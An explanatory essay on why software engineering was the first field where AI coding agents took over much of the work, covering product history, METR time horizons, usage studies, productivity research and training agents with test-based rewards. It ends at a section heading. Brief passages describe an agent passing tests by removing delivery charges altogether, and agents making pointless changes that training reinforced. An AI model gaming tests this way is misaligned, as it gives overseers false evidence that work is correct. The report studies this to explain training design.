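# Why software engineering was the first field in which AI agents took over much of the work

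## From code suggestions to coding agents

Since 2021, AI systems have taken over a growing share of software engineering, which is the work of writing, testing, repairing and maintaining computer programs. The first widely used systems suggested the next few lines of code while a programmer typed. Systems in late 2026 accept a task in ordinary language, work on it for hours if necessary, and return a finished change for someone to review. Programmers call these later systems agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools in a loop, for example to run commands or edit files. An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it works without a person directing or approving each step. Programming moved from suggestions to agents before most other knowledge work did, and people disagree about why.

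### One bug fix, from report to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The customer complains, and someone at the shop files the complaint as an issue, an entry in the software team's list of faults and requests.

The shop's program is stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and the full history of changes to them. Anyone on the team can see who changed which line and go back to an earlier version. A programmer copies the repository into a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where she can break things without affecting the live shop and then restore the starting state. She searches the files for the delivery rule and finds a line that waives the charge when the total is "greater than 50" instead of "at least 50".

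Before correcting the line, she writes a test, a small program that runs other code and reports whether it behaved as required. Her test gives the delivery rule an order of exactly 50 euros and checks that the charge is zero. The test fails, which confirms that she has found the fault. She corrects the line and the test passes. Then she runs the few hundred tests her colleagues have written over the years, in case the correction has broken something else. She opens a pull request, a proposed change to the repository submitted for review before anyone merges it. A colleague reads it, asks whether gift cards count towards the 50 euros, and merges it.

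Fixing an issue in a real software project can take hours. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected 18 issues from two large public projects, one with 100,000 lines of code and the other with 8 million. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR restored each repository to its state before the fix, so that an agent could start where the maintainer had. Much of the history of AI in programming concerns which steps of such a fix still required a person.

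### Where a language model comes from

Each of these systems contains a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers make one in two broad phases. In the first, the model learns from an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. The training software shows it a passage and has it predict the next word or piece of a word. The guesses are random at first, but after each one the software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. Over a very large number of guesses, the model picks up grammar, facts and the habits of programming languages without anyone writing out the rules for it. It becomes good at continuing text plausibly, but plausible code can still be wrong.

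The second phase uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training software adjusts it towards those that score well. People can supply the scores, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It learned from human judgements of its answers to follow instructions, whereas earlier models had merely continued a text. A program can also supply the scores, for instance by running tests on the model's code. In the shop example, the model would attempt the repair many times, each time in a fresh copy of the sandbox, and the training would strengthen whatever led to the attempts that passed.

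### What the person still did

OpenAI's Codex model of 2021 belonged to the first phase. The company built it by further training its general model GPT-3 on public code from GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their repositories. According to the University of Virginia's *Historical Foundations*, a set of course notes on coding agents, Codex solved about 29% of a collection of short programming problems on the first try. Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which opened to a limited group in June 2021 and to everyone the next year. A programmer typed the name of a function (a short, reusable piece of program) with a line describing its purpose, and Copilot proposed the rest. It could have completed the shop's delivery rule correctly, but a programmer would still have had to find the right place in the code, judge the suggestion, run the tests and open the pull request. The Virginia notes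 call Copilot the first coding agent in widespread commercial use, but that is a loose use of "agent", because Copilot ran no commands and got no feedback on whether its suggestions worked.

Chat assistants came next, with ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer could paste in the delivery rule and the customer's complaint and ask what was wrong. The assistant would explain the fault and write a corrected version, but it had access only to what she pasted in. She copied the answer back into the file, ran it, and pasted any error message into the chat. A study by Olausson and colleagues, summarised in the University of Virginia notes, found that models repaired more of their code when given the error message, though the gains were smaller than researchers had hoped. Still, software could do this copying and pasting in the programmer's place.

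In 2024 developers automated this work with agents such as Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced in March, and SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers released weeks later. These systems let a model open files, edit them and run commands across a whole repository, and returned the output of each command so that the model could choose its next step. Developers usually tested such agents on SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues published in 2023. To pass, a system has to find the right file in an unfamiliar project and fix the fault without breaking other tests. Leading models solved under 10% of the set in 2023. By late 2024 the best agents solved about half of a subset that people had checked for fairness. An agent could now sometimes take a fix like the shop's from issue to proposed change, but a person still described the problem, prepared the sandbox, read the result line by line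 and took over when the agent failed.

Two products released in 2025 made agents part of ordinary working life. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February, runs in the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. It works in the programmer's own files and by default asks before changing them. In May, OpenAI revived the name Codex for an agent that works by itself on a computer in the cloud. In *OpenAI Codex Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from that year, the researcher Hanson Wang and the product lead Alexander Embiricos describe the difference as pairing with an AI versus delegating to it. With Codex, the user hands over a task, and the agent works for up to 30 minutes and returns a pull request.

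Wang says that OpenAI's earlier model o3 did very well in programming contests but often wrote code that a professional team would not have merged. So OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3's successor professional conventions, such as matching the style of the existing code and describing a pull request properly. It also trained the agent in the same kind of sandbox that customers would later use.

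Embiricos says that at one o'clock in the morning before the launch of Codex, engineers had been stuck for hours on an animation that would not play properly. One of them pasted a description of the bug into Codex and ran it four times. Three attempts failed and the fourth fixed it. This was roughly how work was divided in 2025, with people describing the task, discarding the bad attempts and reviewing the good one. Wang expected human review to last for the foreseeable future, because whether code is correct often depends on things that nobody thought to put in the request, as with the shop's gift cards.

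During 2026, people began running agents for longer and running many at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside the company regularly started more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which requires several agents running in parallel. According to OpenAI figures relayed in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), by October the average OpenAI researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the day's typical peak. Running time measures only activity, and an agent can run for hours without accomplishing anything useful.

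The person's remaining work is mostly deciding and checking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent took around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People also step in when work goes wrong. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

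### How long a task agents can finish

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives agents the same tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which an agent would succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, released in August 2025, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

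The horizon has since risen faster than people close to the work expected. In January 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, as Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks long enough to tell strong models apart, and by May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

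*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a longer and harder set of tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information.

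The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. An error of that size would change a horizon of one working week to two days or to more than two weeks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

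A larger reservation is that METR's original tasks are tidier than everyday work, on which agents do worse. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a computer can apply. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than regular employees. The Rundown AI, citing OpenAI's November figures, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents at the company completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Even at October's rates, the tasks that agents complete unaided about half the time are around two or three hours long, far short of a week.

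Performance also varies sharply with the type of job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from the same figures, that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on the training of new models but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. The extrapolated figure for September is 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation and some from the stricter standard of success, so the gap alone doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks,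 and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. As of late 2026, then, an agent can finish about a week's software work when someone has specified it fully and a program can check it, but it has roughly even odds of finishing a few hours' work unaided on the tasks that colleagues actually give each other.

### Five explanations

There are five main explanations for why programming reached this point early. Automatic tests let a computer check a program cheaply and repeatedly, both while a model is being trained and after an agent finishes a task. Programmers work with files and commands, in an environment that software can operate directly and reset after a mistake. They have also published a vast amount of code and corrections to it, from which models could learn the work. Developers tend to adopt new tools early and can adapt them to their own needs.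 Finally, AI companies also depend on software engineers, which gave them a reason to build coding agents first.

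## In what sense software engineering came first

The claim that software engineering came first can be about ability, use or autonomy. Agents may have been able to do software work before they could do comparable work in other fields, people may have used them for software before they used them for much else, or people may have let them work unsupervised in software first. Any one of these can be true without the others. An agent may be able to draft a contract that no law firm would ask it to draft, and a company may leave a very simple agent unsupervised because little can go wrong. The five explanations also differ in which of these claims they can explain. For example, a large stock of public code could make models good at programming, but it would not give anyone a reason to stop checking the code those models write.

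Ability is the hardest of these to compare across fields, because researchers have done so much of their testing in software. METR's time horizon, for example, is based mostly on software tasks, so its steep rise does not show that accounting or law lagged behind. To show that, researchers would have to test the same agents on comparable work in each field. Use and autonomy are easier to compare, because the companies that run the models can analyse their own traffic.

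### What people use agents for

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of 998,481 tool calls randomly sampled from its public API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few percent. The title of The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates the result, since about half of the calls fell outside software engineering.

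The sample is an imperfect measure of where people use agents. It covers only Anthropic, whose models are popular with programmers. Claude assigned the labels, and for privacy reasons nobody at the company could read the underlying data to correct them. The most serious problem is that the sample counts calls instead of tasks. Fixing a bug can take dozens of calls, while answering a customer's question may take one or two. Suppose a coding task needs ten times as many calls as a task in any other field. Software's 50% of calls would then represent only about 9% of tasks, and a field with 4% of calls would have about 7% of tasks, so software would still lead, but barely. Anthropic cannot supply the real ratio, because it has no reliable way to group the calls on its API into tasks. The same distortion affects its economic reports. Anthropic (2026) noted in March that Claude Code splits coding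 work into smaller requests, each of which gets its own label.

Counts that use other units are therefore more useful than a bigger sample of calls. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute counted the tools themselves, collecting 177,436 that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Of these, 67% were for software development and other IT work, and packages devoted mainly to such work accounted for 90% of the downloads.

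Those figures are skewed too. IT work is a broader category than software engineering, and includes tools for search and security. Downloads also favour people who install tools by hand. Download counts include a developer who adds a tool to a coding agent, but not an office worker who switches on the same tool as a ready-made connector in a chatbot. On Smithery, a registry that records how often agents use a tool, the IT share was 80%. A Claude model did the sorting here too, although 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with 78% of its labels.

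Stein also compares the share of computing and mathematical work across several platforms. These include OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access models from many companies, and Comet, a web-browsing agent from the search company Perplexity.

| Platform and period | Unit | Computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to November 2025 | text processed | 58.0% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | usage | 51.7% |
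| Claude.ai chat, November 2025 | conversations | 36.0% |
| Comet, July to October 2025 | queries | 30.4% |
| World workforce, 2023 to 2024 | workers | 1.8% |

Some of this traffic comes from ordinary requests rather than agents. Still, computing's share of usage is far above its share of the workforce on every platform, whichever unit the platform counts in, and the same is true in plain chat, where no agent is involved. Programmers were already heavy users of AI in any form, so part of their lead in using agents comes from that earlier use.

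Two other counts are less clear-cut. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first public database of deployed agents. Stein reports that 74.6% of its 67 systems specialised in software engineering or in "computer use" (operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard). Computer use can serve almost any office job, so the figure does not isolate programming. Stein also cites a survey in which 69 people who build agents reported the fields their agents served. Technology came first at 48%, followed by finance and banking at 44% and corporate services at 42%. Software's lead is therefore very large in the volume of agent activity but much smaller in the number of organisations using agents.

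Newer figures show office work following about a year behind. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which offers Claude Code's abilities in a chat window for people who never open a command line. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions from May, from more than 600,000 organisations. Business operations, such as merging scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4%, writing and slide decks 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%. Programmers mostly write their code in Claude Code, so the low share for software development does not mean that coding has declined, and the study gives no totals for comparing the two products. Within Claude Code, data analysis and document writing also grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic's study of those sessions.

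### How far people let agents work alone

The case that software came first is weaker for autonomy. In the February study, Claude also scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that followed explicit instructions and high scores for those that operated independently. Small changes to code scored between 3 and 4, about the same as restaurant reservations. Releasing bug fixes to live websites scored 4.8. Agents that sorted incoming customer-service requests scored above 6, those that watched an inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages scored 7.5, and those that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7.

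Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons. Claude could not tell whether the trades were real or whether a person reviewed the results. Even so, the pattern makes sense. Watching an inbox is a narrow job that an agent repeats all day without new instructions, so the agent can be highly autonomous with little ability.

Software stands out for the autonomy agents have over work that involves many choices. In its June economic report, Anthropic (2026) had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each session left to Claude's judgement. For 26 of 31 types of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. For example, the median session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but contained a single user instruction in Claude Code. About two thirds of the overall gap came from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest from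 a different mix of tasks. The gap was smaller, but still present, among sessions that ran on the same model.

This suggests that the product and its users matter, as well as the model. Claude Code's design encourages people to hand over a whole job, and they do so even when the job is not programming. The comparison also cannot rule out that its users were already happy to delegate. Still, the agent usually works only briefly without interruption. In early 2026, the median uninterrupted stretch in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

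### The rival claim of customer service

Customer service arguably came before software, at least for simple requests. The payments company Klarna began using an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models in early 2024 and published its first month's results on 27 February (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Klarna’s AI chatbot*). Cognition did not announce Devin until the following month, and Claude Code was a year away.

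According to OpenAI, Klarna's assistant held 2.3 million conversations that month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were about as satisfied as with human staff and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Chain Store Age reports that the assistant handled refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors, as well as questions about balances and spending limits. Customers could still ask for a person.

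Two thirds is the share of chats the assistant handled, not the share of problems it solved. The closest measure of how many it solved is a 25% fall in repeat inquiries, but some of those customers may simply have given up. "Managing" a refund could mean paying it out or only taking down the details, and an agent could do much damage only if it paid refunds out. The figures also come from two companies that wanted the project to look good.

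They do, however, make it possible to estimate how large the tasks were. If a full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, 700 employees work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. The software issues that METR collected took their maintainers 1.3 hours on average. While coding agents still failed at most realistic repairs, customer-service agents were doing paid work at scale with nobody approving each reply, but their tasks were very small. Klarna seems to have drawn a similar distinction at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's success had changed the company's hiring in a way that disadvantaged everyone except engineers.

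Customer service seems to have lost its lead in later counts. It accounted for at most a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample and 0.8% of Cowork sessions in May. Both figures probably understate the use of agents in customer service, since a customer's question takes few calls and Cowork is a tool for office staff, not for a company's customers. But Klarna itself reversed course on AI, as the press reported in May 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite this reversal as an example of the risk that companies which cut staff will have to rehire.

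On the evidence, customer service came first in both use and autonomy for short, standard requests, while software engineering came first for longer jobs in which the agent has to work out what to do next. Part of the reason may be that a company sets its refund policy before a customer writes in, so the agent only has to apply it. A programmer's request often leaves some decisions open.

### Which part of the job agents took over

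Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, divide software work into three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning the work. Executing covers designing and writing the code. Delivering covers testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining it, and being accountable if it fails. The layers are kinds of work rather than successive stages, and a programmer may switch between them many times a day. In the online shop example, deciding means settling whether gift cards count towards the 50 euros, executing means finding the faulty line and changing it, and delivering means approving the change and answering for it if customers are still paying too much.

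Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the outer two, deciding and delivery, largely as they were. Deciding is hard to hand over because it depends on users' needs, market demand, the organisation's priorities and sometimes legal requirements. They accept that agents will make more of these decisions over time. But a decision that any company can delegate no longer gives it an advantage over competitors, so people will move on to harder ones. Their argument about delivery rests partly on the unreliability of today's agents. Even if agents became reliable, societies could choose to keep a person accountable for the result through laws and professional norms.

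The boundary between the layers is not sharp. Narayanan and Kapoor place testing under delivery, yet coding agents routinely write and run tests. Agents have also taken on more of the work of running finished software. Deploying, configuring and monitoring systems grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Agents have left people a narrower part of delivery, which is judging whether a change is acceptable and taking responsibility for it.

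If agents have sped up only part of the job, companies should be writing much more code without finishing much more software. Two large studies found this pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared several generations of coding tools. According to IT Brew's summary of the results, which cover more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, agents that work alongside a programmer raised the number of lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases of finished software by only 20%. (Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the same study, put the rise in releases at 30%.) In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew moderately, but the total time people spent using apps did not increase.

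Demirer and colleagues argue that the gap exists because a product needs both the work that AI speeds up and the human work around it, so the human work limits output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that if AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, companies increase their ratio of AI work to human work by only about 2.5%.

A simple calculation shows how strongly this limits output. Let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and assume that they matter equally at the outset. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula that economists normally use gives an output of (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), which also starts at 1. If A rises to 8 and H stays at 1, output rises to about 1.26, and it stays at about 1.26 however much further A rises. Under the assumption of equal weights, eight times as much code could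 therefore lead to only about a quarter more software.

The other study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) by Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton, analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers follow their engineering teams' work, and included code changes, issue tracker entries and calendar appointments. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares how output changed at a firm after adoption with how it changed over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted the tools or never did.

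The design works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing depends heavily on how long a firm spends on security reviews, legal approval and pilot projects, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. The assumption could still fail, for instance if well-run firms approve tools faster and also improve faster.

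Chen and Stratton found that assistants that suggest code had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents had larger and clearer effects, raising the same three measures by 30%, 20% and 23%. These increases are far below the 741% among GitHub developers, partly because Chen and Stratton measure whole firms, including engineers who hardly use the tools.

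The amount of work firms finished barely changed after they adopted agents. Chen and Stratton counted the issues and "epics" (whole projects or features) that each firm resolved. Both counts rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the data exclude a rise of more than 12%. The counts would miss progress if teams had started to take on bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. They also found no significant effect on employment. They can rule out that agents reduced firms' total staff by more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%.

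The extra code piled up at code review, where the shop's programmer waited for a colleague to read her pull request. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The programmer Addy Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the hard part of engineering is now deciding whether to trust code, rather than writing it. Narayanan's June essay showed the layers for deciding and delivering as largely unchanged, but his later slide, which Fortune (2026) described in July, shows that they have grown.

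It is unclear how long review will remain a bottleneck. The data end in March 2026, only 13 months after the release of Claude Code, and firms may not have reorganised yet. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers who ran the GitHub study expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better models will be enough. The disagreement is partly about what review is for. A good enough agent could take over review if the purpose is to find mistakes, but if a particular person must agree to answer for the change, a better agent makes that person's job easier without removing it.

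## Automatic tests as the main reason

A program can make some of the judgements a reviewer would otherwise make. The shop's new test runs in a fraction of a second, and anyone can repeat it thousands of times at almost no cost. Some prominent AI researchers think checks like this are the main reason AI took over programming and certain other kinds of work first. Their argument is mostly about the training check, the grading of a model's attempts while a developer trains it. Tests also help with the user check, the work a person does to decide whether to rely on a finished result. A field with a good training check can still leave its users with a lot of checking to do.

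### The case for verifiability

The best-known version of the argument is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei. He observes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take far longer to do than to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks to score its attempts. Wei therefore proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

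The word "proportional" is loose, since verifiability has no unit. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the shop's bug fix has most of them. One is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. The shop has promised free delivery from 50 euros, so nobody disputes what it should charge on an order of exactly 50, though people could easily disagree about gift cards until someone decides. Wei also wants a check that takes a few seconds. The shop's new test is that fast, though the full set of tests for a large project can run for many minutes. The check should also be able to handle many solutions at once, and a developer can test copies of a program side by side on as many computers as she is willing to rent.

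The two remaining properties fit less well. Low noise means that the score closely follows the quality of the solution. Most objections to the argument concern this property, because a bad fix can pass. Continuous reward means that the check can rank many solutions from worse to better. Wei's example, a geometry puzzle of the kind Google's AlphaEvolve system works on, is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Any two answers can be compared by size, whereas a bug fix only passes or fails. Wei replies that developers can average passes and failures over many examples. This average measures a model's quality finely, but it cannot rank two fixes that both pass, even if one is unreadable.

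Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in his 2025 essay *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Today, he argues, the best predictor is whether a computer can verify the work, because an AI system can then practise it. The practice environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, efficient, so that the system can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. The bug fix meets all three conditions, because a developer can restore the repository to its state before the fix, run many attempts in parallel and score them with the tests.

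Nothing on Wei's list corresponds to resetting, which is a property of the working environment. Even excellent tests would be of little use in training if every attempt changed the live shop. Karpathy's version of the argument therefore relies partly on the environment, which is a separate explanation for software's lead.

Karpathy expects progress on work that no program can verify to depend on imitation, or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. That would explain why current models have advanced fastest in mathematics and code and more slowly in creative and strategic work. Wei adds that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that people have proposed, and that most of them were easy to check. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to check have difficulty becoming popular. Fast progress on hard-to-check work would therefore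 barely show up in benchmark results, even if it were common. Experiments in which developers trained an agent on tests and measured the result are better evidence.

### How tests train an agent

Training starts with a task, usually an old issue from a public repository, and the code as it was before the fix. Suppose the shop's delivery fault is one of several thousand such tasks. The training software has the model attempt the repair eight times, each time in a separate copy of the sandbox. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

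The software then runs two groups of tests on each attempt, which *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the fault, so they failed before the fix and must pass after it. In the shop, this is the test with an order of exactly 50 euros. Pass-to-pass tests worked before and must keep working, such as tests that the shop charges for delivery on an order of 40 euros but not on one of 60 euros. Without them, an agent could succeed by removing delivery charges altogether. In the basic scheme, an attempt scores 1 if it passes every test in both groups and 0 otherwise. This score is a verifiable reward, meaning it comes from a program or a known answer instead of a person's or a model's opinion.

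Next, the software has to decide how strongly to adjust the model after each attempt. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ from one another. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, for each passing attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58, for each failing one. The update makes the model slightly more likely to repeat what it wrote in the two passing attempts and slightly less likely to repeat what it wrote in the six failing ones. Over thousands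 of tasks, habits that tend to lead to a pass, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code, become more common.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for each attempt. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula is strictly undefined. In practice, the task has no effect on the model, because there is no difference between good and bad attempts to learn from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and draws new tasks until it has a full batch of groups that contain both passes and failures.

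Training on hard tasks wastes computing power when every attempt in a group fails, because the model learns nothing from that group. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With 64 attempts, the chance falls below 4%. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a coding agent on batches of 16 tasks, with 64 attempts at each. But if a model never solves a task, more attempts won't help, because training with tests can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally.

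The method also assigns credit crudely. An agent may take dozens of steps in one attempt, and all of them receive the same advantage, including the wrong turns in an attempt that eventually passed. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes how this affected DeepSWE, an agent that the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released in July 2025. Agents sometimes found a correct fix by chance and then kept making pointless changes, which training reinforced along with the fix. The team therefore ignored any attempt that ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted its work. A smaller model's performance collapsed when the team trained it without this rule.

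Song and colleagues instead gave unfinished attempts half credit if they passed, because about 24% of the attempts that the software cut off had already solved the issue. Their agents often kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting a fix, so the software submitted the unfinished work automatically. Both projects also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division gives extra weight to tasks that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail.

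### What training on tests has achieved

DeepSWE is the cleanest trial of the argument because it learned only from test results. The team started with Qwen3-32B, a general model that anyone can download, and showed it no examples of repairs by people or stronger models. They trained it on 4,500 tasks, none from repositories used in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for fairness. In each round, the agent made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, which took 512 sandboxes at once. Training took six days on 64 high-end AI chips. After 200 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from about 23% to 42%.

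Other open projects trained models that had more preparation or faced different tasks. Song and colleagues first had their models imitate successful repairs by two stronger models, then trained them on tests. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), Mohsin, Kim and colleagues rewarded their agent for writing good tests as well as correct fixes. The table gives each model's success rate before and after reinforcement learning.

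| Project | Model size (parameters) | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (Jain) | 32 billion | SWE-bench Verified | about 23% | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | 32 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Song and colleagues | 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| *SWE-Universe* | 30 billion | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42% |
| Mohsin and colleagues | 30 billion | 270 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 35.2% | 43.0% |

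Reinforcement learning helped every time, but by very different amounts. Before this training, the larger model that Song and colleagues used had solved only 6.2% of the benchmark, though with different agent software. Imitation raised its score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning added only 3.6 points. These figures suggest that tests contributed only a small final improvement.

But the imitation also depended on tests. Song and colleagues discarded every repair that failed the tests and every task that the stronger models always or never solved, then trained their own models to imitate what was left. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already trained agents on recorded attempts at 2,438 real tasks with tests, using what they describe as the first training environment for software engineering agents. Success rates rose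 by up to 19 percentage points. A field without automatic checks would need people to sort the good examples from the bad.

Good tests are not enough by themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training models, describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a reward of 0 or 1. The tests were real and the reward accurately reflected their results, but the team could not make the project work. Silent groups are probably part of the reason, since a small model fails most of these tasks on every attempt. DeepSWE used a model more than twice as large and 16 times as many tasks.

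Larger developers can train this way at a much greater scale. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Coder model in 20,000 environments running in parallel. The open projects show that the method works, but the leading American companies publish little about their training, so it is unclear how much of Claude's or GPT's ability comes from this method.

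### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

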